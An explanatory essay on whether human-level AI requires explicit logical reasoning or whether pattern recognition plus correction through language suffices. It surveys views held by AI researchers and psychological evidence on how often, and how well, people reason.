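# Does human-level AI need explicit logical reasoning, or is pattern recognition corrected by language enough?

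## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

A person who walks into an unfamiliar kitchen can immediately tell which objects are chairs, but usually can't fully explain how. They might say that a chair has legs and a seat, but that description includes stools and excludes beanbags. The same person can conclude that Socrates is mortal from the statements that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. They can explain this reasoning completely, and anyone who accepts the two statements has to accept the conclusion. Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have argued over which of these abilities, pattern recognition or logical reasoning, a machine needs in order to think as well as a person, and whether one can substitute for the other.

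Geoffrey Hinton, a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, described the two original camps in a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). One camp took its model from logic. It held that intelligence is reasoning, and that reasoning means applying rules to premises to reach conclusions. The other took its model from the brain and wanted to explain perception, memory and analogy first. The brain-inspired camp produced nearly everything people now call AI. The remaining dispute is whether its systems still lack something the logic camp was right about.

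### Recognising and reasoning

Pattern recognition means responding to a case based on its resemblance to cases already learned, without stating a rule. Explicit reasoning is deliberate thought in stated steps, each meant to follow from earlier ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized a similar distinction between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. In *On logic and generative AI*, Gurevich and Blass (2024) repeat his demonstration of the difference. If you ask a friend to multiply 23 by 78 in his head while you are on a walk, he will almost certainly stop walking.

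Kahneman's distinction does not exactly match the one in the AI dispute. He separates effortless thought from effortful thought, and the writer Sarah Constantin (2017), in *distinctions in types of thought*, treats this as different from the distinction between what people can spell out and what they cannot. A learner driver, for example, tries very hard but still could not write down the rules of driving. The AI dispute is more about whether reasoning uses explicitly stated steps than about how much effort it takes.

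Logic itself comes in grades, and the Socrates argument needs the higher of two. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". To propositional logic the three sentences about Socrates are sealed units, P, Q and R, and nothing about P and Q yields R. Predicate logic opens the sentences up. It has names for things, predicates for their properties, and the two quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The general premise becomes:

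*For all x, if x is a man, then x is mortal.*

When x is Socrates, the premise becomes "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal". Since Socrates is a man, it follows that he is mortal. A critic of the premise would use "there exists", because the premise is false if there exists even one x who is a man and not mortal. In an early statement of the present dispute, *strong ai isn't here yet*, Constantin (2017) contrasted this kind of rule with prediction from experience: 999 mortal men give good reason to expect that the thousandth is mortal too, but only the rule makes it certain.

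### Networks, tokens and chains of thought

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a connection strength, called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explained to Mounk how a network could find a bird in a photograph. One unit might receive input from six pixels, three on the left and three on the right, with large positive weights on the left and large negative ones on the right. If both sides are equally bright, the inputs cancel and the unit stays off. If the left is bright and the right is dark, the unit turns on, detecting a small piece of edge. Units in the next layer combine edges into something that might be a beak or an eye, and units in the layer after that respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions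 to make a head.

Developers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. They start with random weights, show the network many labelled pictures, and calculate, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the answer. They adjust the weights accordingly, which might raise a picture's score for "bird" from 55 to 55.001 per cent, and repeat the process many times. In an example from Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, when the pictures are of furniture, the images of chairs end up clustered together inside the network, although nobody has written a definition of a chair. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. To change them, developers have to train the network further, which they call fine-tuning.

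A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to supply the right answers separately. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each pass of the input through the network's layers produces one token, which the program adds to the text before running the network again. Gurevich and Blass point out that the model uses about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the choice. It cannot stop and think, and in 2024 they concluded that in this sense it has only System 1.

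A chain of thought is a way around that limit. It is text that a model writes before its answer, so that later passes can use what earlier passes produced. Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward chains of thought that lead to correct answers.

Reasoning can be spelled out in steps and still be bad. In the StarTalk interview, Hinton gives the example of an old trick question: a boat carries a captain and 35 sheep, so how old is the captain? Many ten-year-olds answer 35. A child might reason in words that 35 is the only number given and that it is a bit young for a captain but acceptable. Hinton thinks language models using a chain of thought work through such problems, and get them wrong, in much the same way.

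### Three claims inside "critical path"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. People who think logic matters for AGI sometimes say that logical reasoning is on the critical path to it. In project management, the critical path is the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. A step can be necessary without being on that path. For example, a family needs a kitchen before moving into a new house, but if the walls and roof take thirteen weeks and a joiner working off-site needs five to build the kitchen, the joiner can start a month late without delaying the move.

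"AGI needs logical reasoning" can mean at least three things. The necessity claim is that a human-level system must be able to reason explicitly. The design claim is that this ability must come from built-in logic, meaning rules, symbols or inference procedures that designers add to a system rather than leaving it to learn them. The timing claim is that work on explicit reasoning determines when AGI arrives. Only the timing claim is about the critical path in the strict sense.

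The necessity claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose developers train a network on text and reward, give it no rules of inference, and find that it can deduce as reliably as a good lawyer. Suppose also that for years afterwards nobody can get it to remember last week's conversation. Explicit reasoning would then be necessary for AGI, but nobody would have had to design it in, and when AGI arrived would depend on progress on memory.

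Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, holds a similar position. Gurevich and Blass quote him saying that language models lack four things: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. LeCun accepts the necessity claim, since his list includes reasoning, but any of the other three could be the last to be achieved. He also rejects hybrids of networks and symbolic logic as "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

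The design claim does not imply the timing claim either. If AGI needs a logical solver, and engineers can connect an existing one to a network in a few months, then built-in logic is necessary but does not delay AGI.

The claim that human-level AI needs explicit logical reasoning can be read in more and less contentious ways. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten equally weighted abilities. One is on-the-spot reasoning, which includes deduction, so a system that fails at deduction cannot get the full score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio are both co-authors, though they disagree about where this ability should come from. The definition leaves that question open because its tests check what a system can do.

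If the necessity claim is only about getting deduction problems right, it is true by definition and hardly anyone objects. The disagreement is about whether a system has to reach its answers by stated steps. In a comment on *distinctions in types of thought*, a reader argued that if two systems give the same output for every input, the difference between their algorithms is irrelevant. Someone replied that the human method is known to be very general, so a machine that works in a similar way, and about as well, is more likely to be general too. The reply has some force, since nobody can test a system on every input.

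### Who holds what

The *built-in logic view* is that designers must build logical machinery into AGI. It combines the necessity claim, in the sense that concerns process, with the design claim. It grew out of symbolic AI, the tradition of writing knowledge as formal rules. One example is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. People entered statements such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile". An inference engine (a program that applies logical rules to such statements) could then conclude that seeing your child would make you smile.

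Few people who think human-level AI needs explicit logical reasoning want to go back to rules alone. Marcus, the best known of them, argues for neurosymbolic AI, which uses neural networks to recognise patterns and symbolic systems to reason. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls a logical solver separate from the language model "unavoidable", because logic depends on operations such as swapping one symbol for another, while language models may do well on tasks from their training but badly on slight variations. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) also presents the hybrid approach as a route to AGI, and as an alternative to ever more computing power and to chain-of-thought prompting. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described in Scientific American, the vast majority of members doubted that neural networks alone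 would reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed.

The view's holders agree less on timing. Marcus argued in a 2026 interview, summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), that pure language models will not achieve AGI without symbolic techniques. AGI would then have to wait for the symbolic work, but it might have to wait for other advances too. Belle and Marcus write that neurosymbolic AI is "likely necessary" for progress but "not sufficient on its own", and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls it a starting point and "not a panacea". Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, comes closer to the full timing claim. He told the magazine that a flexible "conductor", able to coordinate networks and symbols in any field of knowledge,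 would be AGI for him.

The *learned reasoning view* accepts the necessity claim, that AGI needs explicit reasoning, but rejects the design claim, because it holds that networks can learn such reasoning. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gave an early version in a conference talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019). He proposed extending deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, to slow and deliberate tasks, to which it had not yet been applied. He expected those tasks to push a network towards discovering for itself the high-level concepts that people handle in language. Attention, a mechanism that gives some of a network's inputs more weight than others, would let the network concentrate on a few concepts at a time, which Bengio compared to a conscious thought.

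This approach does not leave everything to the data. Bengio's next major statement, written with Anirudh Goyal, was *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). An inductive bias is a preference, often supplied by the designer, for some kinds of solution over others, so the difference between this approach and the built-in logic view is one of degree. A designer who shapes a network to handle a few concepts at once has built something in, but has not given it rules for what follows from what. Bengio's recent work also falls outside the built-in logic view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he described a neural net with some added machinery, similar to a chain of thought, that takes questions about statements and is trained to estimate the probabilities that the evidence supports.

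People who hold the learned reasoning view can disagree about whether deep learning has already achieved such reasoning. In 2019 Bengio described it as work that deep learning still had to do. Someone who believes that reasoning models have since done it will think the main obstacle to human-level AI is something else.

Someone can reject the design claim without accepting the necessity claim. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, says in the Scientific American article that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". A person could agree with him and still doubt that explicit reasoning is needed at all.

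That doubt leads to the *sufficiency view*, on which pattern recognition plus language-level correction is enough for AGI. This view rejects the necessity claim as a claim about process, and therefore also rejects the design and timing claims. The argument for it starts with how people think. *Rationality is about pattern recognition, not reasoning*, a forum essay, argues that reasoning plays a relatively small part even in good thinking, and that good mathematicians do not make their discoveries by it. The essay's example is that most people recognise a cat without effort, but writing a procedure that reliably does so takes great scientific ability.

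Hinton's view of people is similar. In the StarTalk interview he said they are quite good at reasoning by analogy but "not much good at reasoning", which they can hardly do before their teens. His favourite example is a choice between two absurd claims, that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. He told Mounk that most men in his culture find the first obviously more natural, and that they don't reach this view through a series of inferences. His explanation is that each word stands for a large set of features, and for these men the features for "cat" overlap more with those for "woman".

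Patterns of that kind are often wrong, so the sufficiency view also relies on language-level correction, which is a change that a statement in words makes to a concept or habit. For example, a child who classes whales as fish, because they look alike and live in the same place, stops doing so after hearing "a whale is not a fish". The child doesn't need to prove anything or know any zoology. If most human competence comes from recognising resemblances, and sentences like this one correct most of the errors, then a network that recognises patterns and can take such corrections would have what it needs for human-level intelligence.

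Hinton shares the sufficiency view's premise about people, but on machines he is closer to Bengio. He told Mounk that "reasoning comes next" once perception and intuition work, and that it matters a great deal for tuning intuitions. His example is a five-year-old who believes there must be a biggest number, then thinks of adding one to it and drops the belief. By 2026 he was describing neural networks that do the reasoning the old symbolic camp had wanted, deriving new beliefs from existing ones and looking for inconsistencies.

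The whale and the biggest number also show where the two views differ. Someone who already knew better corrected the child about whales, but the five-year-old had no one's correction and needed a step of reasoning to find the mistake. A defender of the sufficiency view can reply that the five-year-old was reusing a response heard elsewhere ("and one more!"), or that such moments are too rare to matter much. The second reply depends on how often people find mistakes by reasoning in this way.

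## How much of human thinking is explicit reasoning?

People who play down explicit reasoning in human thought usually claim that it is rare, that it comes after a conclusion has already been reached, and that it is biased. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a judge might reason only a few times a week but do it well, and a politician might reason all day to defend opinions he formed by instinct. Psychologists have mostly tested the claims separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

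### How often people reason

Fire commanders have to make life-and-death decisions in seconds. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They drew up a timeline of each incident and marked every point at which the officer could have done something else. At 127 of these 156 points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. At 18 the officer compared options, and at 11 he had to devise a new course of action. Most officers didn't think they had been making decisions at all. The interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves, for example by asking what a foolish novice might have done.

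One officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and his colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together in the usual way.

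These are memories of events, some of them years old, and the researchers didn't formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. Their method was biased against their own conclusion, though, because they asked about rules and calculations first and turned to other explanations only when officers couldn't name any. A bigger problem is that they counted only comparisons between options, which are just one kind of reasoning. At a chemical plant, an officer cooled the storage tanks with water so that they wouldn't explode, then shut the water off before using foam, because the water would have diluted it. He considered only one plan, but he might have reached it by following a familiar routine or by working through a short chain of inferences.

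Firefighters also relied less on recognition when the fire was unfamiliar. A blaze at an oil pumping station lasted almost a week, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They weighed or constructed options at 12 of 22 decision points, usually in a group. *Trust Your Head or Your Gut?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a similar pattern in everyday life. Whether people decide by gut or by reason depends little on their personality and much more on the kind of decision. Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust where the environment has stable regularities and the expert has had a good chance to learn them. Firefighting meets these conditions much better than long-range political forecasting does.

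Chess masters calculate moves, but much of their skill is also recognition. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In the middle-game positions, which had about 25 pieces, the master got about 16 right on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembers each group as a single item.

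Three players is a tiny sample, but later researchers confirmed most of the result. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* recounts that, in pooled data from many experiments, experts have a slight advantage even on random boards. This correction supports the explanation, because the advantage probably comes from a few familiar groups that turn up by chance. A 2017 analysis of 45 studies, with 1,401 participants, found the same kind of advantage across other fields, including music and programming.

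Still, remembering a position is different from choosing a move. Chase and Simon built on work by Adriaan de Groot, who had found that masters examine about as many moves as weaker players do, or even fewer, but better ones. So masters still calculate, but recognition gives them good moves to consider. Chase and Simon also believed that over years of practice, this quick perception replaces slow, conscious deduction. If so, counting how often experts reason now will miss the reasoning they did while training.

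The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tried to sample thought directly. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes the method. People carry a beeper that goes off at random about six times a day, and they write down whatever was in their mind just before each beep. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through the notes with them. They repeat this over several days because most people are at first poor at separating what they experienced from what they assume they experienced.

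*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier study of this kind found inner speech in 26 per cent of samples. About 22 per cent of samples contained a thought with no words, images or other symbols (a sample could contain several kinds of experience). When Heavey and his colleagues gave 260 students a questionnaire instead, the students' average estimate for inner speech was 68 per cent. The students were not the same people who carried beepers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people greatly overestimate how much they think in words.

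Even the 26 per cent is mostly not reasoning, if Hurlburt's examples are typical. One woman noticed a restaurant while driving and said to herself, "Thai food!" Another was looking at her foot and thinking that her little toe was ugly. But some wordless thoughts may be inferences that the person could spell out if asked. Beeper samples can't show how often people reason, but they are evidence against the idea that people spend most of their time reasoning in inner speech.

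The mathematician Keith Devlin argues in *People are rational; but are they logical?*, a column for the Mathematical Association of America, that even mathematicians don't find their logical proofs by logic. In his view, they recognise a problem as belonging to some type, which suggests what to try. *Rationality is about pattern recognition, not reasoning* supports the same view with a story from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. As Poincaré stepped onto an omnibus while thinking about other things, he suddenly saw that transformations he had used in one area of mathematics were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

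In *Science and Method* (1908), Poincaré wrote that before the insights came, he had spent a fortnight at his desk trying to prove that the functions he was studying could not exist. He also warned that the feeling of certainty is sometimes false, and that a mathematician finds this out only when trying to write the proof. Devlin, too, thinks deliberate reasoning helps before the insight as well as after it, because it can create new types and prepare the mind to recognise the right one. A commenter on the forum essay objected that mathematicians constantly think of pairs of logically related statements, even when they aren't writing a proof, and that this is part of why their thinking works.

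### Reasons that come afterwards

Poincaré and the fire commanders were describing their own thinking, which people often do inaccurately. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

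In another experiment, students memorised word pairs and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several such pairs, learning the words doubled the rate of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers with remarks like "my mother uses Tide". Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own response, so they give a cause that seems generally plausible. An outsider who only hears about the situation will often guess the same reasons.

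Attempts to repeat some of the well-known later experiments on unconscious influence have failed, including one in which words about old age supposedly made students walk more slowly. Kahneman, who had given such work a chapter in his bestseller on the two systems, admitted in 2017 that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". The stockings experiment has a different limitation. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so the result shows that people invent reasons when they have none, but not that a person who works through a tax return step by step is wrong about the steps they took. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something.

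*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives more striking evidence that people invent reasons. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. He then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap at once 13 per cent of the time, and no more than 26 per cent of the time if we count those who later said they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

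Researchers have also found this effect, known as choice blindness, with jam, tea and political opinions. But people can detect the switch more often with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the face experiment and had a trained interviewer guide some participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. These participants then detected the switch 80 per cent of the time. They seem to have had some access to how they had chosen but didn't normally use it.

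In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that moral reasoning also tends to come after the fact. An intuition usually produces the judgement, and reasoning follows when the person has to justify it to someone. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are glad they did. Most people immediately say it was wrong. They then mention birth defects or emotional harm, and the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out. Many end up saying that they know it is wrong but can't explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

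The original dumbfounding study had only about 30 participants, and Haidt and his co-workers never formally published it. Other researchers have since reproduced the behaviour but disagree about what it means. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that most people don't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so their reasons are still good ones given what they believe. Once the researchers took this into account, few dumbfounded people were left. Even Haidt thought that people do reason their way to a judgement, though rarely, and that other people's arguments can change a person's intuitions.

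### Mistakes that depend on the subject

Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

The answer is E and 7. An odd number on the back of the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. The K doesn't matter, because the rule is only about vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the rule holds if there is a vowel on its back and doesn't apply if there is a consonant.

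Peter Wason devised this puzzle in 1966, and hardly anyone solves it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Insight into a Reasoning Task* (Johnson-Laird and Wason, 1970) pooled the answers of 128 people. Only five chose the right pair, while 59 chose the vowel and the even number and 42 chose the vowel alone. This difficulty is among the most reliable findings in the psychology of reasoning, and by 2018 researchers had collected 228 experiments on the task and its variants.

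Most people do much better when the same puzzle is about underage drinking. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, gave students in Florida a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The four cards showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose "beer" and "16", while none solved the abstract version. British students had done well with a rule about postage on sealed envelopes, but this result did not replicate with the Florida students, who had no experience of such a rule. Knowing a rule from their own lives helped the students, but realistic content alone was not enough.

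This looks like pattern recognition, though the comparison isn't quite fair. In the drinking version the student takes the rule as given and looks for people breaking it, whereas in the abstract version the student has to find out whether the rule is true. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the usual wrong answer in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994). Suppose you want to know whether a certain mushroom makes people ill. You would question people who ate it and people who are ill, but not everyone who is healthy. This corresponds to choosing the E and the 4. It is a sensible way to investigate a rule about rare events, and people may be applying it out of habit to a puzzle it doesn't fit.

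Many people seem to pick the symbols that the rule mentions, without testing the rule at all. In *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975) gave some people a rule of the form "if there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". Most chose the B and the 3, which is correct for this rule. But when the rule has no "not", people still choose the B and the 3, which is then wrong. Their written explanations did change with the rule. They said they were trying to prove the rule false when their choice was right, and to prove it true when their choice was wrong. Wason and Evans concluded that one process had chosen the cards and another had produced the explanation, which was an early version of today's two-systems theory.

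People also judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The table gives the share of people who accepted each kind of conclusion.

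| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points and a valid argument raised it by 32, so belief mattered more than logic, but logic still mattered a good deal. Logic seemed to matter most when the conclusion was hard to believe, as if people check an argument only when they dislike its conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged this last point in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs* (2010). By their analysis, a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call any argument valid, but they still tell valid arguments from invalid ones about as well.

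Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning has such faults because it evolved for arguing with other people, not for thinking alone. A person who wants to persuade others will look for points that support their own side, and can start with weak ones and wait for objections. A listener has to be more careful to avoid being misled. The theory predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments and much more demanding when they judge someone else's.

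In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested this with a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved some reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later the experimenters showed them one of their own explanations as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was bad. Groups also benefit from this skill at judging other people's arguments. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a version of Wason's card task, which 9 per cent of those working alone solved, compared with 75 per cent of small discussion groups.

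Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary story is hard to test, and groups may do less well on questions that have no provable answer. The group result supports part of the sufficiency view, because what other people say does correct many errors. But the students heard arguments for "E and 7", not just the answer, and they had to recognize that those arguments were better than their own.

### The same mistakes in people and models

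People might reason more consistently about everyday situations than about logic puzzles, which are unusual. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday cause and effect. They wrote 433 short scenarios, each with one gap and two possible answers, and each person completed 55 of them. One scenario was "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." The right answer is still "North of", because turning around doesn't move Chicago.

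People were right 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Details that should not have mattered changed the results. People did better on north-and-south questions about distant places such as Chicago (64 per cent) than about nearby objects such as a painting (58 per cent). Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people picture a city on a map, where north is fixed, but picture a painting in a room, where they think in terms of front and back. If so, questions about front and back should be easier with nearby objects. They say in their discussion that this happened, but their averages show that people did worse with nearby objects (67 per cent) than with distant places (75 per cent), so the content may have mattered for a different reason.

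A follow-up with scenarios that differed by one word gave a much larger effect. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people said the coffee gets colder, but less than 1 per cent said this of stew. Some people may have assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless the stew would be heated. That would be a reasonable way to read a story, but it still depends on knowing what usually happens to stew.

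Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether people were just careless. They recruited a second group (70 people according to the results, 49 according to the methods) and later gave them another try at the questions they had got wrong. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong the second time almost fourfold. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

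The models tended to do worse on the same questions as people. Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best, though it was right only 61 per cent of the time. Its performance across the 22 combinations of topic and question format had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The strongest models matched people less well because they made fewer mistakes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87.

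To find the source of the human-like pattern, the researchers then examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from some tokens to others. To find out what a head responds to, they ran the model on one scenario and replaced that head's output with the output it had produced for a slightly different scenario. In some pairs of scenarios the difference changed the right answer, such as "South" for "North", and in others it should not have mattered, such as "mountain" for "painting". They classed a head as abstract if replacing its output affected the model's answer more in the first kind of pair, and as content-sensitive if the effect was larger in the second.

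Gemma had both content-sensitive and abstract heads. When the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads, its answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced this resemblance less than switching off randomly chosen heads. The researchers found the same overall pattern across 15 models. This is good evidence that the models' human-like performance on these questions came mainly from parts that respond to content. However, content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage could disrupt more of the later processing, and the researchers did not match the randomly chosen heads for layer.

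The experiment is much weaker evidence about people than about the models, because nobody switched anything off in a human brain. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce human patterns of error without sharing the process that produced them. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can also represent abstract structure, and point out that someone who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the error. Their direct finding about people is that everyday causal judgements vary with irrelevant content in consistent ways.

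In an earlier study, Lupyan found the same thing with a rule everyone knows. People who can say exactly how to tell odd from even numbers are slower to recognise 798 as even and often call it odd. Many of those who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400.

### Fast logic

So far, quick thinking has looked like pattern recognition and slow thinking like logic. In the standard two-systems theory, slow thinking (System 2) may step in when the answer from quick thinking (System 1) is wrong. A favourite example is a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. If the theory is right, people who answer correctly should mostly think of 10 cents first.

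Wim De Neys and his colleagues tested this by asking people to answer each problem twice. Participants give the first answer within a few seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which leaves little room for deliberation. They can then take as long as they like over the second. Bence Bago and De Neys used this method with syllogisms and probability problems in *Fast Logic?* (2017), and with the bat-and-ball problem in seven studies in *The Smart System 1* (2019). Many people gave the tempting wrong answer both times, but those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time too, so slow thinking had corrected fewer mistakes than the theory predicts.

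This counts against the view that fast thought is illogical, but it doesn't clearly support the opposite view. Correct fast answers might come from pattern recognition, learned through years of school mathematics and argument. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found evidence for this in *Logical Intuition Is Not Really About Logic* (2022). Earlier researchers had shown that an argument's validity affects people's judgments even when they are asked only whether its conclusion is believable, which suggested that people notice logic automatically. Ghasemi and his colleagues wrote arguments that look valid or invalid on the surface but whose premises neither prove nor rule out their conclusions. These arguments affected people's judgments just as much, so people seem to have been responding to surface features that usually accompany validity.

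Other critics doubt that there are two systems at all. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that the theory groups together features that often occur separately. System 1 is supposed to be both effortless and unintentional, but an experienced driver steers intentionally with little effort or attention.

*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) tested whether careful decisions need a separate process from intuitive ones. The researchers gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, each with predictions from four experts with known success rates. They told about half the participants to choose quickly and intuitively and the rest to take their time and reflect. They then compared several explanations of the choices, response times and confidence ratings. Some were step-by-step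 rules, such as following the most reliable expert who prefers one stock to the other. The alternative was a small network in which evidence and options strengthen or weaken each other until the network settles on one option.

The network model fit most people best in both groups. The people who took their time made better choices, but they showed no sign of switching to step-by-step rules. For this kind of decision, deliberating seems to mean running the same process more carefully. However, all the evidence was on the screen, and participants only had to weigh it. The experiment had no task like multiplying 23 by 78 in your head, where you have to remember one result while you work out the next.

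## If explicit reasoning is rare, is it dispensable?

If people mostly recognise patterns and only now and then reason, it is tempting to conclude that a machine could reach their level without reasoning at all. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People seldom reason explicitly.
2. People have human-level intelligence.
3. An ability that people seldom use contributes little to their intelligence.
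4. Therefore, a machine could have human-level intelligence without reasoning explicitly.

The psychological evidence gives the first premise a fair amount of support, and the second is true by definition. People tend to leave the third unstated, and it is false as a general rule. A pilot spends only a few minutes of a ten-hour flight landing, but being able to land is essential to the job.

The time people spend using an ability is a poor guide to how much would go wrong without it. The fire commanders whom Klein and his colleagues interviewed relied on recognition at about four decision points in five. The remaining decision points still averaged nearly one per incident, though they probably occurred disproportionately in unfamiliar fires. A machine that could only recognise situations might handle most of the commanders' decisions and still lose many buildings. Requiring AGI to do only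 "nearly all" cognitive work doesn't show that explicit reasoning is dispensable either, because a rare step can still be part of a great many jobs.

A defender of the sufficiency view can drop the third premise and argue that recognition could do whatever reasoning does in those rare moments, or that reasoning is itself a kind of recognition. Both arguments are stronger than the argument from rarity.

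### Rare but important

In *distinctions in types of thought*, Constantin agreed that explicit reasoning is rare but denied that it is dispensable. She wrote that an ordinary adult spends the most time in a state of awareness, as when looking out of a train window, less in effortful attention, as when climbing a mountain, and the least in explicit systematic thought, as when writing a proof.

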